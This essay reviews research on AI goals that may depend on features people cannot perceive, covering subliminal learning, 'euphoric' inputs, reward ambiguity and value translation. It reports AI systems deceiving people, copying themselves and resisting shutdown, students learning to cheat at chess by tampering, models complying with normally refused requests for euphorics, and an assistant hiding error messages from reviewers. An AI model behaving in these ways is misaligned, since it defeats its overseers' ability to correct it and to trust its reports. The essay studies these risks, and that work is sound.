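*AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025), written for the AI Futures Project, lists six possibilities for the goals of Agent-3, a hypothetical AI that can do the work of a skilled AI researcher. Agent-3 might follow its written specification, or its developers' intentions, even where these conflict with the specification. It might pursue a distorted version of either. It might seek reward itself, or proxies for reward, including generally useful things like knowledge and resources. The sixth possibility covers everything else, such as ideas about AI absorbed from science fiction or conclusions from moral philosophy.

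Kokotajlo and his colleagues Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland each estimated how likely each kind of goal was to feature prominently in Agent-3's behaviour. The figures can add up to more than 100% because a system may have several goals.

| Kind of goal | Kokotajlo | Larsen | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written specification | 25% | 5% | 40% |
| Developers' intentions | 15% | 30% | 40% |
| Distorted version of these | 70% | 40% | 50% |
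| Reward itself | 50% | 5% | 20% |
| Proxies and generally useful goals | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Other | 50% | 90% | 50% |

A goal based on an unseen feature would usually count as a proxy, but the forecasts for proxies don't estimate how likely an AI is to acquire such a goal. Kokotajlo's examples are all things people can name, including curiosity, a dislike of repetition and an urge to raise any score counter on the screen. The forecasts could be just as accurate if people could name every proxy. The three forecasters also disagree widely, and Kokotajlo describes them as extremely uncertain.

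An unseen feature might also be only part of a goal. All three forecasters put between 40% and 90% probability on a system that weighs several goals against one another. The plum robot's score, for example, combines visible quality with ultraviolet brightness. A system could similarly have a goal close to helpfulness or honesty, with an unseen feature affecting its choices in borderline cases. That seems more likely than a goal that depends only on the unseen feature, because visible clues usually help predict reward too.

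The main argument against this route is that training seems to favour simple or salient goals. During training in one of the maze experiments, the cheese was always near the top right-hand corner. The agent learned to go to that corner first, then to the cheese if it was there. It could have earned the same rewards by learning to get cheese in that corner and avoid it everywhere else, but it didn't. Kokotajlo concludes that some concepts must be easier for networks to learn as goals than others, though nobody can yet reliably predict which ones. He also notes that it is hard to explain plausibly how most specific goals in the "other" category would arise. A language model already has concepts of honesty and helpfulness from its training text, and pursuing those would also earn plenty of reward.

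But a feature can be simple for a network without being simple for a person. Ultraviolet brightness is about as simple as a feature can be for a robot with the right camera, because it comes straight from the sensor. A sum of forty thousand pixel comparisons would be a very complicated goal to learn from scratch, but a network that had already learned to calculate that sum to make predictions would need only a small further change to start valuing the result. The argument from simplicity is therefore strongest against complicated features that the system has no other use for.

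The advantage of an unseen feature also shrinks as visible evidence improves. If the noise variance of the plum's appearance were 0.05 instead of 1, the best estimate of its quality would be $(20h + 4n)/25$. The sprayed plum would score 0.16 and the superb-looking one 2.4. Unseen features are therefore most likely to shape goals where people's measures are poor and a machine's sensors are good. This is a greater concern for a system that learns mainly from chemical sensors or genomes than for an assistant that learns mainly from human writing.

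## Evidence from language models that respond to signals people cannot read

Even language models, which learn mainly from human writing, respond to some signals that people can't read. In one line of experiments, models acquired preferences from lists of numbers that look random. In another, images that look like noise to people changed models' choices and the moods they reported.

### A liking for owls in lists of numbers

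Alex Cloud and colleagues described the first effect in 2025 and called it *subliminal learning*. Their experiment uses two copies of one language model. They tell the first copy, the *teacher*, in a *system prompt* (a standing instruction that comes before the conversation) that it loves owls and thinks about them all the time. The teacher then continues lists of three-digit numbers, and the researchers discard any answer that contains anything else. They *fine-tune* (further train) the second copy, the *student*, on the remaining answers. The student never sees the instruction about owls, but it often answers "owl" when asked for its favourite animal. For comparison, the researchers train a control student on numbers from a teacher without that instruction.

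Cloud and colleagues found strong effects in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. They also reported that computer code and written reasoning could carry a trait, and that a student model could acquire a tendency towards harmful behaviour as well as a liking for an animal.

In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the experiment on models that anyone can download, because OpenAI no longer offers the fine-tuning service used in the original. Each student learned from 10,000 lists. When the teacher was told to love Donald Trump, a student based on the model Qwen named Trump in about 78% of its answers about politicians, compared with 0.06% for the control. In a separate check, a simple classifier could barely distinguish a panda-loving teacher's lists from control lists, scoring 0.53 where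 guessing scores 0.5.

The effect exists but varies across models and traits. Qwen students whose teachers preferred elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the controls did, and the Ministral model showed almost no effect for any trait. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports meaningful transfer from a prompted teacher in only one of four models.

### Why a shared starting point might matter

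Cloud and colleagues also offered a theoretical explanation, which Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) summarise in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. According to their summary, if teacher and student start with the same settings, then under suitable conditions, imitating the teacher's outputs on any subject moves the student's settings in a direction aligned with the teacher's.

A simplified version of the argument takes only a few lines. Let $\theta_0$ be the settings both models start from, and suppose the teacher acquired its trait through a small change $\Delta_T$. Let the matrix $J$ record how much each output on the number task shifts when each setting changes. The teacher's outputs on that task then shift by about $J\Delta_T$. The student begins at $\theta_0$ and takes one small training step of size $\eta$ to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's.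 Its settings change by

$$\Delta_S = \eta\, J^{\top} J\, \Delta_T, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta_T \cdot \Delta_S = \eta\, \lVert J \Delta_T \rVert^2 \ge 0 .$$

The student therefore moves partly in the teacher's direction, or at worst at right angles to it. If the teacher's change was a training step that increased its preference for owls, then to a first approximation the student's step can't reduce the student's preference for them. The numbers can be unrelated to owls, as long as they depend on some of the settings that the teacher's training changed. The guarantee doesn't hold for a student with different starting settings, because its $J$ would be different.

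The argument covers only small steps and does not estimate the size of the effect. It also assumes that the teacher's settings changed, but a system prompt changes only the teacher's input.

Cloud and colleagues found, as the theory would suggest, that the owl preference did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Tang and colleagues tested the dependence in more detail with small Pythia language models. They counted how many students gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than every control student did, and measured the typical rise in that probability among those students.

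| What teacher and student shared | Students above every control | Median rise among them, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 |
| Starting settings, but not the order of the original training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Order of the data, but not starting settings | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

The last column overstates the typical effect because it leaves out every student that failed to beat the controls. Still, far more students succeeded than would be expected by chance. A shared starting point therefore helps a lot in these models but isn't necessary. In a second model family, OLMo, a shared starting point made little difference unless teacher and student were the same model.

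### Whether the effect depends on one training method

Most of these experiments used *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), a cheap form of fine-tuning. It leaves each of the model's original weight matrices $W_0$ alone and adds a correction that is the product of two narrow matrices:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r} B A .$$

The *rank* $r$ limits how many independent directions the correction can use, and $\alpha$ sets its scale. Nief, Fu and colleagues argued in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) that the effect is a fragile by-product of this method. In their experiments, the trait was transmitted most strongly at intermediate ranks, weakly at very low or high ones, and not at all under full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the model's weights.

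Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, traced the weak results at low ranks to the *learning rate*, the size of each training adjustment. Nief and colleagues had used the same learning rate for every rank, but low ranks need a much larger one. When Feng and colleagues tuned it for each rank, transfer was strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily as the rank rose. With about 25,800 lists from a teacher that favoured cats, a rank-1 student named cats as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. With 500,000 different lists, the fully fine-tuned student also acquired a strong preference for cats. Tang and colleagues also obtained transfer with full fine-tuning, in a much smaller model.

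Feng and colleagues suggest that the preference is a simple way for the student to fit the data. A student that memorises its lists has more to memorise with every new list, while a single shift towards cats helps to predict them all. If so, anything that pushes training towards simple solutions, including a low rank or more data, should strengthen the effect. Restricting how far a model can change may therefore not keep hidden traits out. Feng and colleagues reported each student at the learning rate that produced the strongest transfer, so their results are better evidence of what can happen than of what usually happens.

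Their answer refutes the claim that LoRA is necessary, but not another of Nief and colleagues' findings. A Qwen student that had learned from a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the system prompt used in training and in 12.9% with no system prompt, compared with 8.9% for the untrained model. Feng and colleagues tested their students with the same prompt as in training, so they did not check whether the preference depended on it. A preference that nearly disappears without the system prompt is too narrow to count as a learned goal.

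### What the numbers carry

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) explain how a teacher model prompted to have a trait can pass it on to a student model. They recorded a model's internal activity on number prompts, with and without an instruction to love an animal, and took the average difference. When they added this difference, called a *steering vector*, to the activity of a model without the instruction, the model behaved largely as if it had been given it. Students trained on the teacher's numbers developed a closely aligned vector. When the researchers reset that part of the student's activity to its original value, more than half of the acquired preference disappeared.

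They then steered teachers with random vectors, which don't correspond to any named trait. The students learned those vectors too, but showed no recognisable trait. One model can therefore pass something to another without producing a trait that an observer could name. But a random direction may not represent any concept in the model either, so this result isn't evidence of an alien concept.

In the owl experiment, by contrast, only the way the preference reaches the student is hidden, since people can read every digit without detecting the preference. Part of the signal may be just slight differences in how often each number occurs. Tang and colleagues replaced all the numbers in their lists with independent random draws that matched the teacher's frequencies, and the Pythia students still acquired 40% to 92% of the original effect. In OLMo models, 5% to 36% survived. Like the robot's forty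 thousand pixel comparisons, a table of these frequencies is simple in kind but far too long to take in by eye.

Researchers can sometimes translate the signal back into English. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) describes a method that first finds a string of numerical values that, used in place of a system prompt, helps the original model predict the lists. The method then prompts the model to repeat its system prompt in words, and builds the answer sentence by sentence, keeping the sentences that best predict the data. The resulting text named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs, while seven standard methods for finding prompts never did. The translation was less reliable when the teacher's trait came from a steering vector. Because the method produces only sentences, it suits traits that can be described briefly.

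Some traits that pass this way are harder to describe than a liking for owls. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) created a small neural network that has 420 random settings and turns four input numbers into four outputs. They used 50,000 examples to train a teacher to predict those outputs. The teacher then wrote word lists and answers to ordinary requests, and the researchers removed all digits and task-related words. The predictions of a student trained on this material accounted for 38% of the variation in the random network's outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher and 27% for the best straight-line formula.

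What the student learned is a case where the description is too long for a phrase, because it would have to list the 420 settings. But the student had to learn from the 32 most likely next words at each point in the teacher's text, along with their probabilities. A student that learned only from the words the teacher chose did no better than guessing the average. The teacher also passed on an ability rather than a preference.

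Dubiński and colleagues also transmitted a tendency to act, in this case cheating at chess, which is easy to name. They steered a teacher model to cheat at a game it could win only by tampering with the program, then trained student models on lists of numbers it generated. The students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

None of these student models tries to obtain more of the number pattern. A student that likes owls has a familiar preference, which it learned from a pattern people cannot read. A model that sought out such a pattern would be more relevant to the question of goals that depend on features humans cannot perceive.

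### Images that look like noise

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (2026), by Richard Ren and colleagues, comes closer to such a case. The study covered 56 models and measured what it calls functional wellbeing: how far a model behaves as if some experiences were good for it and others bad, whether or not it is conscious. Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, sets out the procedure in detail. The researchers gave a model two records of conversations, formatted as if it had taken part in them, and asked which had made it "more happy / less sad". From many such choices they estimated a value for each experience, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. In the usual form of this model, the chance of choosing $A$ over $B$ is

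$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative bell curve. If the means are 1 apart and both standard deviations are 0.5, the model should choose $A$ about 92% of the time.

The researchers also asked models to rate how happy each experience had made them, from 1 to 7. Across 42 models, the ratings had an average correlation of 0.47 with the values fitted to the models' choices, and the agreement was closer in more capable models. The researchers then trained simple predictors to estimate the values from the internal activity of twelve models. These predicted choices with 82.9% accuracy, compared with 84.6% for the values fitted directly to the choices. Models given a command to end conversations tended to use it more in conversations with low values, though this tendency was much stronger in some models than in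 others.

Ren and colleagues then searched for inputs that models would prefer as strongly as possible, which they call *euphorics*. To make an image, they started from random noise and adjusted the pixels thousands of times so that the model would choose the image over alternatives. The program that fooled image classifiers worked similarly, but here the score came from the model's stated preferences. The images still look like noise to people, while the models described them as things like kittens, baby pandas, or a smiling woman holding a laughing baby.

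The search used only the choices, so the other measures served as a check on it. *Addiction, emotional distress, dread of dull tasks* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the images also improved models' reported moods, made their writing more cheerful and made them less likely to end a conversation, without lowering their scores on standard tests of ability. Reversing the search produced images with the opposite effects. One model that had seen such an image answered a question about the future with the single word "grim", and the share of clearly negative experiences nearly tripled. The oddness of a noisy picture can't explain the results, because the two kinds of image had opposite effects.

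Gioino also describes an experiment in which models chose repeatedly among several options, one of which delivered a euphoric. The models came to choose that option most of the time. Models that had been exposed to euphorics were more likely to comply with requests they would normally refuse if promised more euphorics.

The researchers also made euphorics out of text, which people can easily read. One begins "Warm sunlight filtering through leaves, gentle breeze" and continues with fresh bread, soft grass and the hand of a loved one. In contrived tests, models chose such a text over saving a human life. That priority is alarming, but the text describes familiar human pleasures.

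The images have features that people cannot recognise, and a complete description of them would be a long list of pixel values. It is less clear why the models prefer them. A model may like kittens and mistake the noise for kittens, just as the plum robot may have mistaken plastic for fruit. Or it may respond to some pattern in the pixels that usually accompanies pleasant pictures, and call it "kittens" for lack of a better word. The readable texts modestly favour the first explanation, since a search through text also ended at familiar pleasures. The evidence is limited because Ren and colleagues set out to produce readable text and would not have found a preference that cannot be expressed in words. A more direct test would be to show the model that the image contains no kittens and see whether it still chooses that image.

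### What the models' answers measure

Williams accepts that the study found orderly choices and internal states that track them, but disputes that these amount to pleasure and pain, even in a functional sense. The same results could come from preferences, from judgements about what is good, or from playing a character. A chess player can follow how the value of a position changes without feeling anything about it. The wording of the question may also lead the model to perform, since asking which conversation made it happier presupposes that it can be happy.

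Even the command for ending conversations has another explanation. A model that has learned which topics are inappropriate might end those conversations for that reason and also describe them as sad. Williams suggests that researchers could rule this out by altering the internal state that tracks the values while leaving the conversation unchanged. Williams cites later work in which Gilg and colleagues did something similar with choices between tasks. Altering the state changed one model's choices but had no effect on a larger model.

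Williams also argues that pleasure should lead an agent to seek more of what causes it, and that the tests of the end-conversation command did not examine this. The repeated choice of euphorics looks like such seeking, but it is equally consistent with a plain preference.

*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) is more optimistic about measuring such states. It proposes three tests: whether several measures agree, whether the state predicts behaviour outside the setting that produced it, and whether a model fine-tuned to have the state still differs from the original when both receive the same conversation history. Ren and colleagues' results partly pass the first two, although an average correlation of 0.47 leaves most of the variation in one measure unexplained by the other.

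A preference that reliably guides action would be enough for an unseen goal, so it matters little whether the model enjoys an image. Whether the model is role-playing matters more. If the choices belong to a character that the model learned from human writing, that character should mostly like things people have written about, which would help explain the kittens and the fresh bread.

### Why so few strange goals have turned up

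In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Joe Carlsmith observes that AI systems have deceived people, tried to copy themselves elsewhere and resisted being shut down, but mostly for reasons people can recognise. The systems were trying to be helpful or harmless, to finish a task, or to act like a familiar kind of character. A few may have wanted power or survival for its own sake. Carlsmith knew of no especially worrying case of an AI going rogue to pursue a goal that seemed truly strange, though he said this could change fast. He also thinks it quite plausible that the motives of current systems would look alien if people really understood them.

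Most later cases have fitted the pattern. Dubiński and colleagues' student models cheated to win at chess. Gioino mentions a March 2026 study in which AI agents drifted towards Marxist rhetoric under simulated bad working conditions. The drift surprised people, but describing it required no new concept. The euphorics come closest to an exception, because models gave up some of their usual restraint to get inputs that, in image form, look like noise to people. But researchers built those inputs on purpose, and the models' own descriptions of them are ordinary.

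How much this record should reassure anyone depends on whether investigators would have recognised a strange goal if there had been one. Suppose someone starts with a probability $p$ that some current system has such a goal, and that investigators would have identified it with probability $d$. If they report nothing, and would never report one by mistake, the probability becomes

$$\frac{p\,(1-d)}{1 - p\,d}.$$

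With $p = 20\%$ and $d = 90\%$, it falls to about 2%. With $d = 10\%$, it falls only to about 18%.

$d$ is probably low, because investigators usually design a test around something they can name, such as blackmail, cheating or resistance to shutdown, and then describe what they find in terms of the nearest familiar motive. Even a familiar trait can go unnoticed if the test doesn't elicit it. Feng and colleagues found that many students answered "Qwen" when asked for a favourite animal, yet kept mentioning the teacher's animal in stories and everyday advice. Anyone who checked Blank and colleagues' students for recognisable traits, without knowing about the random vectors, would have concluded that those students had learned nothing from their teachers.

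The record is still evidence against strange goals that often override everything else a system is doing. If systems had such goals, people would keep seeing elaborate behaviour with no apparent purpose. A goal that mostly agrees with helpfulness and affects only borderline choices would not produce such behaviour.

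## Telling a system what humans value when its concepts differ

If investigators could easily miss a strange goal in a finished system, it would be better to give the system the right goal from the start. *Value specification* means telling a system what to aim for, through rules, examples, feedback or written principles. All of these methods have to deal with a mismatch between what people can perceive and describe and what the system can represent. For feedback, a few lines of algebra show exactly where the mismatch lies.

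### Two rewards that fit every judgement

Suppose the plum-picking robot tries to work out what the inspector wants from comparisons between crates. Let $o(s)$ stand for everything the inspector can observe about a crate $s$. Let $z(s)$ be its excess brightness, meaning how much brighter it is in ultraviolet than its visible contents would lead one to expect. Here are two candidate rewards:

$$R_1(s) = f(o(s)), \qquad R_2(s) = f(o(s)) + \lambda\, z(s).$$

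If brightness followed visible ripeness exactly in the original orchard, $z$ was zero for every crate and the two rewards were always equal. A common model of human choice makes the chance that the inspector prefers crate $A$ to crate $B$ depend only on the difference between their rewards. Each judgement $D_i$ then has the same probability under both candidates, and Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(R_2 \mid D)}{P(R_1 \mid D)} = \frac{P(R_2)}{P(R_1)} \prod_i \frac{P(D_i \mid R_2)}{P(D_i \mid R_1)} = \frac{P(R_2)}{P(R_1)}.$$

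Every factor in the product is 1, so a million further comparisons in the same orchard would leave the robot's odds unchanged. The two rewards differ only when the plastic sheeting appears. If a crate of ripe plums has $f(o) = 10$, a crate of scraps has $f(o) = 0$ and $z = 4$, and $\lambda = 3$, then $R_1$ is higher for the plums (10 against 0) and $R_2$ is higher for the scraps (12 against 10).

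A more capable learner would do no better. As *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains, if two rewards would lead an expert to behave in the same way, the data have the same distribution under both, so no estimation method can distinguish them. Some of this ambiguity is harmless. For example, adding a bonus for entering a state and subtracting it on leaving does not change the best course of action. The term in $z$ does matter, because it changes the best action as soon as $z$ varies.

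The unseen term doesn't even have to be zero in training. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse a person who sees only part of what an AI does and forms beliefs about the rest. Let $G$ list the true value of every possible course of events, and let each row of the matrix $B$ give the person's beliefs after one possible observation. The person's judgements then depend only on $BG$, the average value given those beliefs. If some other list $G'$ satisfies $BG' = 0$, then

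$$B(G + G') = BG,$$

and a person who valued things according to $G + G'$ would give exactly the same feedback.

In one of their examples, an assistant installs software and can choose to suppress error messages. A successful installation leaves the same log either way. Suppose someone who reads this log thinks there is an 80% chance that the assistant left error messages on. If success is worth 6 either way, the average is 6. If success is worth 1 with error messages on and 26 with them suppressed, the average is still $0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 26 = 6$. An assistant that adopted the second set of values would suppress error messages whenever it could, and comparisons between logs could never provide evidence against those values.

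The ambiguity is sometimes smaller than this suggests, because the value of a course of events must be the sum of the rewards for its states. In another of Lang and colleagues' examples, this requirement removes the ambiguity entirely. They also simulated four cases, and a learner that assumed the person could see everything did not find the best behaviour in any of them. A learner with an exact model of the person's beliefs found it in three, although they attribute one of those successes to luck. In practice, nobody has an exact model of what a person believes about the things they can't see.

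### What could break the tie

New measurements are the most direct remedy, provided somebody knows what to measure. If the inspector gets an ultraviolet camera, $z$ becomes part of $o$, and the inspector can take it into account when judging crates. Lang and colleagues suggest combining many judgements that are easy to collect with a few that are harder to collect, in which the evaluator sees everything.

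The learner may be able to help with that. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) builds on recent work in which robots used statistical patterns in their teaching data to detect features whose importance the teaching had not settled. It proposes that the robot point out those features when it asks for the person's preferences. The plum robot might notice that excess brightness had never varied, and show the inspector two crates that differ in it. The method assumes that someone has supplied a list of candidate features. The person also has to understand the question, which would be easy if it were about ultraviolet brightness but practically impossible if it were about a weighted sum of forty thousand pixel comparisons.

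People can also give feedback in more than one environment. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, prove that even unlimited feedback in one environment can leave the reward ambiguous. They assume a reward of the form $w \cdot \phi$, where $\phi$ lists the features and $w$ gives their weights. Feedback in an environment can constrain $w$ only along directions in which the features of two possible courses of events there can differ. If no route through a maze touches lava, feedback on those routes cannot reveal how bad lava is. Another environment helps if it adds a new direction.

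The experiments used sets of 50 small mazes, with 10 in each set held back to test the learner. One teacher chose environments and feedback to cover as many directions as possible, while another sampled the same amount of feedback at random. In the unseen mazes, the first teacher's learners made no serious mistakes in the simpler kind and almost none in the kind with lava. The second teacher's learners made serious mistakes in both. The difference came from which mazes the teacher used rather than how many. When teaching by demonstration in the simpler mazes, the first teacher used 4.3 mazes on average and the second used 5.2. In the lava mazes, two routes picked at random rarely differed in whether they touched lava, so most comparisons between them taught the learner little.

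The careful teacher already knew the true reward and every feature that mattered. Blind variation could still work in the orchard, because an inspector can see that plastic isn't fruit without knowing why the robot picked it. It would not help with the two kinds of installation, because their outcomes look identical to the person judging them. An unseen feature is a much smaller problem when people can recognise its bad effects.

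The remaining remedy is to prefer simpler goals. When the judgements fit two rewards equally well, the odds between them stay where the learner started. A learner might halve a goal's starting probability for every extra bit needed to describe it. If $R_2$ takes 20 more bits to describe than $R_1$, the learner will favour $R_1$ by about a million to one, and feedback from the orchard will not change those odds.

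Favoring the shortest description of a goal works well for ruling out an unseen term added to a goal that is already complete, but it works badly when the unseen feature can replace the visible one. If a robot perceives a kind of brightness that humans can't see, "pack whatever is bright" could be the shortest description in the robot's own terms.

### What a person's values refer to

So far the right reward has been among the candidates, and the difficulty has been identifying it. Wentworth's essay *The Pointers Problem* raises a more basic difficulty: human values may not be defined in the system's terms at all. People care about things like trees and other people's happiness, which are variables in their own models of the world. The pointers problem is to work out which variables in the world, or in another agent's model, correspond to those, and what "correspond" means.

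Wentworth illustrates what can go wrong with an AI that asks someone to rank possible worlds based on pictures of them. One world has a genocide in an obscure country, which the person would care about deeply but probably won't notice in the pictures. If pictures of other such worlds include news reports of mass graves, the person ranks those worlds low. The AI may then infer that people object to news coverage of genocide, rather than to genocide itself.

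Having a person rank the AI's actions instead of pictures avoids some of these problems, but the person must then predict what the actions will do. Some actions may not even fit into the person's model of the world. For instance, someone from before modern science could hardly rank proposals for genetic engineering.

Watching what people choose has a limit much like the one in the orchard. Suppose a person's utility is $u_1(X) + u_2(Y)$, where $X$ covers everything their actions can affect and $Y$ is the happiness of strangers they will never influence. Any $u_2$ adds the same amount to every option, so it doesn't affect their choices, and even a perfectly rational person's behaviour gives no evidence about how much those strangers matter to them. This becomes a serious problem when the observer is an AI whose actions can affect $Y$.

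An AI trying to help a person whose concepts differ from its own can plan with the person's model of the world and inherit its mistakes, or plan with a better model of its own, which may not include the things the person cares about. Wentworth thinks the AI can often avoid both problems. Trees, for example, form a repeating pattern. Examining one tells an observer something about the others, so even an alien would have reason to notice the pattern. Ghosts don't correspond to anything in the world, so a good method of translating the person's concepts into the AI's should report an error for them.

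A comment on the essay objects to seeking one general method for outsiders to impose. People have long experience of discovering that something they valued isn't real, and they have views about how to respond. The comment therefore proposes that an AI learn how people would want their concepts revised, and revise them that way. This seems right for ghosts, where no fact about the world settles the answer. But the AI would then have to identify another human concept, that of a revision someone endorses.

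### Carrying a goal into a new model of the world

De Blanc proposed a mechanical procedure for a simpler version of this problem, in which an agent replaces its model of the world with a better one and must adapt its utility function to the new model. Each model has a finite number of states. For every action $x$, a matrix $T^x$ gives the probabilities of transitions between states, and a matrix $A$ gives the probability of each observation in each state. The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one.

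The procedure looks for a map $\phi$ that translates new states into old ones, and a map $\psi$ that translates back. Either map can divide a state's probability among several others. A good pair of maps comes close to satisfying

$$\psi\, T_0^x\, \phi \approx T_1^x, \quad \phi\, T_1^x\, \psi \approx T_0^x, \quad A_0\, \phi \approx A_1, \quad A_1\, \psi \approx A_0 .$$

The first condition means the agent could translate a new state into old terms, use the old model to predict the effect of an action, translate the prediction back, and get roughly what the new model predicts. The second is the same test with the two models swapped, and the last two require the models to agree about observations. Once a program has found the maps that fit best, the old utility function $U_0$ becomes $U_0\,\phi$ in the new model.

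De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can step left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. In the best of ten runs, the program matched each new end with the corresponding old end, new cell 2 with old cell 2, and new cell 4 with old cell 3. It split the new middle cell almost evenly between old cells 2 and 3. The agent's goal therefore becomes standing at the new right end, as most people would expect.

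De Blanc worked out only that goal, but the same map also translates others. The second row of the table shows the result for an agent that wanted to stand in cell 3.

| Old goal | New cell 1 | New cell 2 | New cell 3 | New cell 4 | New cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old cell 4 (right end) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Old cell 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |

In the old corridor, cell 3 was both one step from the right end and two steps from the left end. In the new one, these are different cells. The procedure gives the full score to the cell one step from the right and about half to the other. The agent's makers may have wanted it near the right end, but they might equally have wanted it two steps from the left, and neither model shows which. The old goal was ambiguous in the same way as "pack what is ripe and bright" in the orchard, and a better model of the world reveals this ambiguity but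 does not resolve it.

A smaller example shows a more basic limit, which is that the best translation may not be unique. Suppose an agent's old model contains a box that holds either a real plum or a plaster one. The box looks the same in both cases, and no action ever opens it or changes what is inside. The agent assigns utility 1 to the real plum and 0 to the plaster one. Its new model also has two states, $p$ and $q$, that look the same and never change. The program could match $p$ with the real plum and $q$ with the plaster one, or the other way round. Both translations would fit perfectly, but the first gives $p$ utility 1 and the second gives it 0.

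The tie arises because de Blanc requires the translation to depend only on the structure of the models, not on how the states are labelled. This requirement is sensible, since labels have no effect on the world, but it prevents the procedure from preserving a preference between states that play identical roles in a model. Some things people care about may come close to this. For example, a missing person being happy and the same person being unhappy may play nearly identical roles in a model.

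De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models, and meant it as a starting point for others. The method also assumes that the agent's sensors stay the same. De Blanc lists extending it to handle new sensors, such as an ultraviolet camera added to a robot, among the open questions.

### Mistaking what someone knows for what they want

De Blanc's agent had both models, but a machine that learns from watching people has to infer their concepts along with their values, and a mistake about one can produce a mistake about the other. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone standing in a bike lane. An observer who assumes that everyone knows what a bike lane is might conclude that this person wants to be hit by a bicycle.

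The usual way to infer values from behaviour is to ask which reward $R$ would make the observed path $\zeta$ a sensible one, given how the world really works. Rane and colleagues instead infer the reward together with the person's *construal* $\tilde{T}$, which is the simplified picture of the world that the person used when planning:

$$P(R, \tilde{T} \mid \zeta) \propto P(\zeta \mid R, \tilde{T})\, P(R, \tilde{T}).$$

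They also give a limit on how much an observer can lose by leaving the construal out. The gap in performance between the two kinds of observer is at most

$$\frac{\gamma\, R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\, \max_{s,a} \lVert T(\cdot \mid s,a) - \tilde{T}(\cdot \mid s,a) \rVert_1 ,$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward in one step, $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count, and the last term measures how far the person's picture departs from reality. Suppose $R_{\max}$ is 1 and the last term is only 0.01. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the most anyone could earn in total is 10, and the limit is 0.9. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the most anyone could earn is 100, and the limit is 99. When the distant future counts for a lot, a small misunderstanding can therefore cost nearly everything, though the formula gives the worst case and most misunderstandings would cost less.

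Rane and colleagues simulated people walking through a small city to see whether the problem arises in practice. Alice would rather have coffee at a bakery than at a fast-food place. She can reach the bakery's courtyard only by cutting through a building that she doesn't know is unlocked, so she goes to the fast-food place. The simulation represented shops as coloured squares and unlocked buildings as light blue notches in dark blue blocks. Each simulated person crossed three grids, and in one of them, someone who ignored the notches could still reach the preferred square.

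An observer that inferred only rewards concluded, confidently and wrongly, that a person like Alice preferred the fast-food place, because she went there two times out of three. The observer that also inferred construals identified her preference correctly, but only because the grids varied. If every grid had blocked the way to the bakery, someone who disliked the bakery and someone who couldn't find a way in would have taken the same paths.

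Rane and colleagues then showed the same paths to 100 people and asked what each walker preferred and whether the walker knew about the notches. In the case like Alice's, 70% identified the right preference, compared with 98% or 99% in the other three cases. People evidently allow for what others know, though nearly a third failed to in the case like Alice's. Their answers correlated at 0.97 with those of the observer that modelled construals and at 0.76 with those of the other observer. These correlations rest on only four cases, so the 70% figure is better evidence.

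In the experiment, the observer knew about something that the walker did not. A machine with better senses than people would often be in that position. A robot that sees ultraviolet might watch a shopper pass over the plums that reflect the most of it and infer that the shopper dislikes them, when the shopper can't see the difference. Rane and colleagues' observer avoided this kind of error by choosing between two construals that its designers had written in advance. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that this would not be enough in real settings, where many more features could matter. The approach requires the machine to have some way of representing how people see things.

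### If human concepts have no short translation

Wentworth and Yudkowsky disagree about whether advanced AI systems would have concepts that match human ones. According to Wentworth, Yudkowsky thinks such a system will model the world in terms so foreign that a faithful translation of a human concept into them would be extremely long and, in the worst case, would not fit inside the system.

If that is so, Wentworth argues, most plans for making AI safe fail for the same reason. People can't give the system human values, because it has no concepts that can represent them. Asking it to follow instructions as people mean them doesn't help, because that meaning also has to be translated into the system's concepts. The instruction "Keep the patients comfortable" could produce the right results in every hospital where people tested it, even if the system's concept only overlapped with comfort.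 A system with the goal of keeping humans alive would apply its own nearest category, and might replace people with other things in that category that took fewer resources to maintain. Wentworth sees no reason for the problem to fade as systems improve, and expects their concepts to become stranger if anything.

The longer a translation is, the more likely it is to contain an error. Suppose training gets each detail of a concept right with probability 0.999, independently of the others. A translation with ten details would then be perfect 99% of the time, while one with ten thousand would be perfect about once in 22,000 attempts. This calculation is crude, since many errors would do no harm, but a system that searches hard for ways to satisfy its goal is likely to find the harmful ones.

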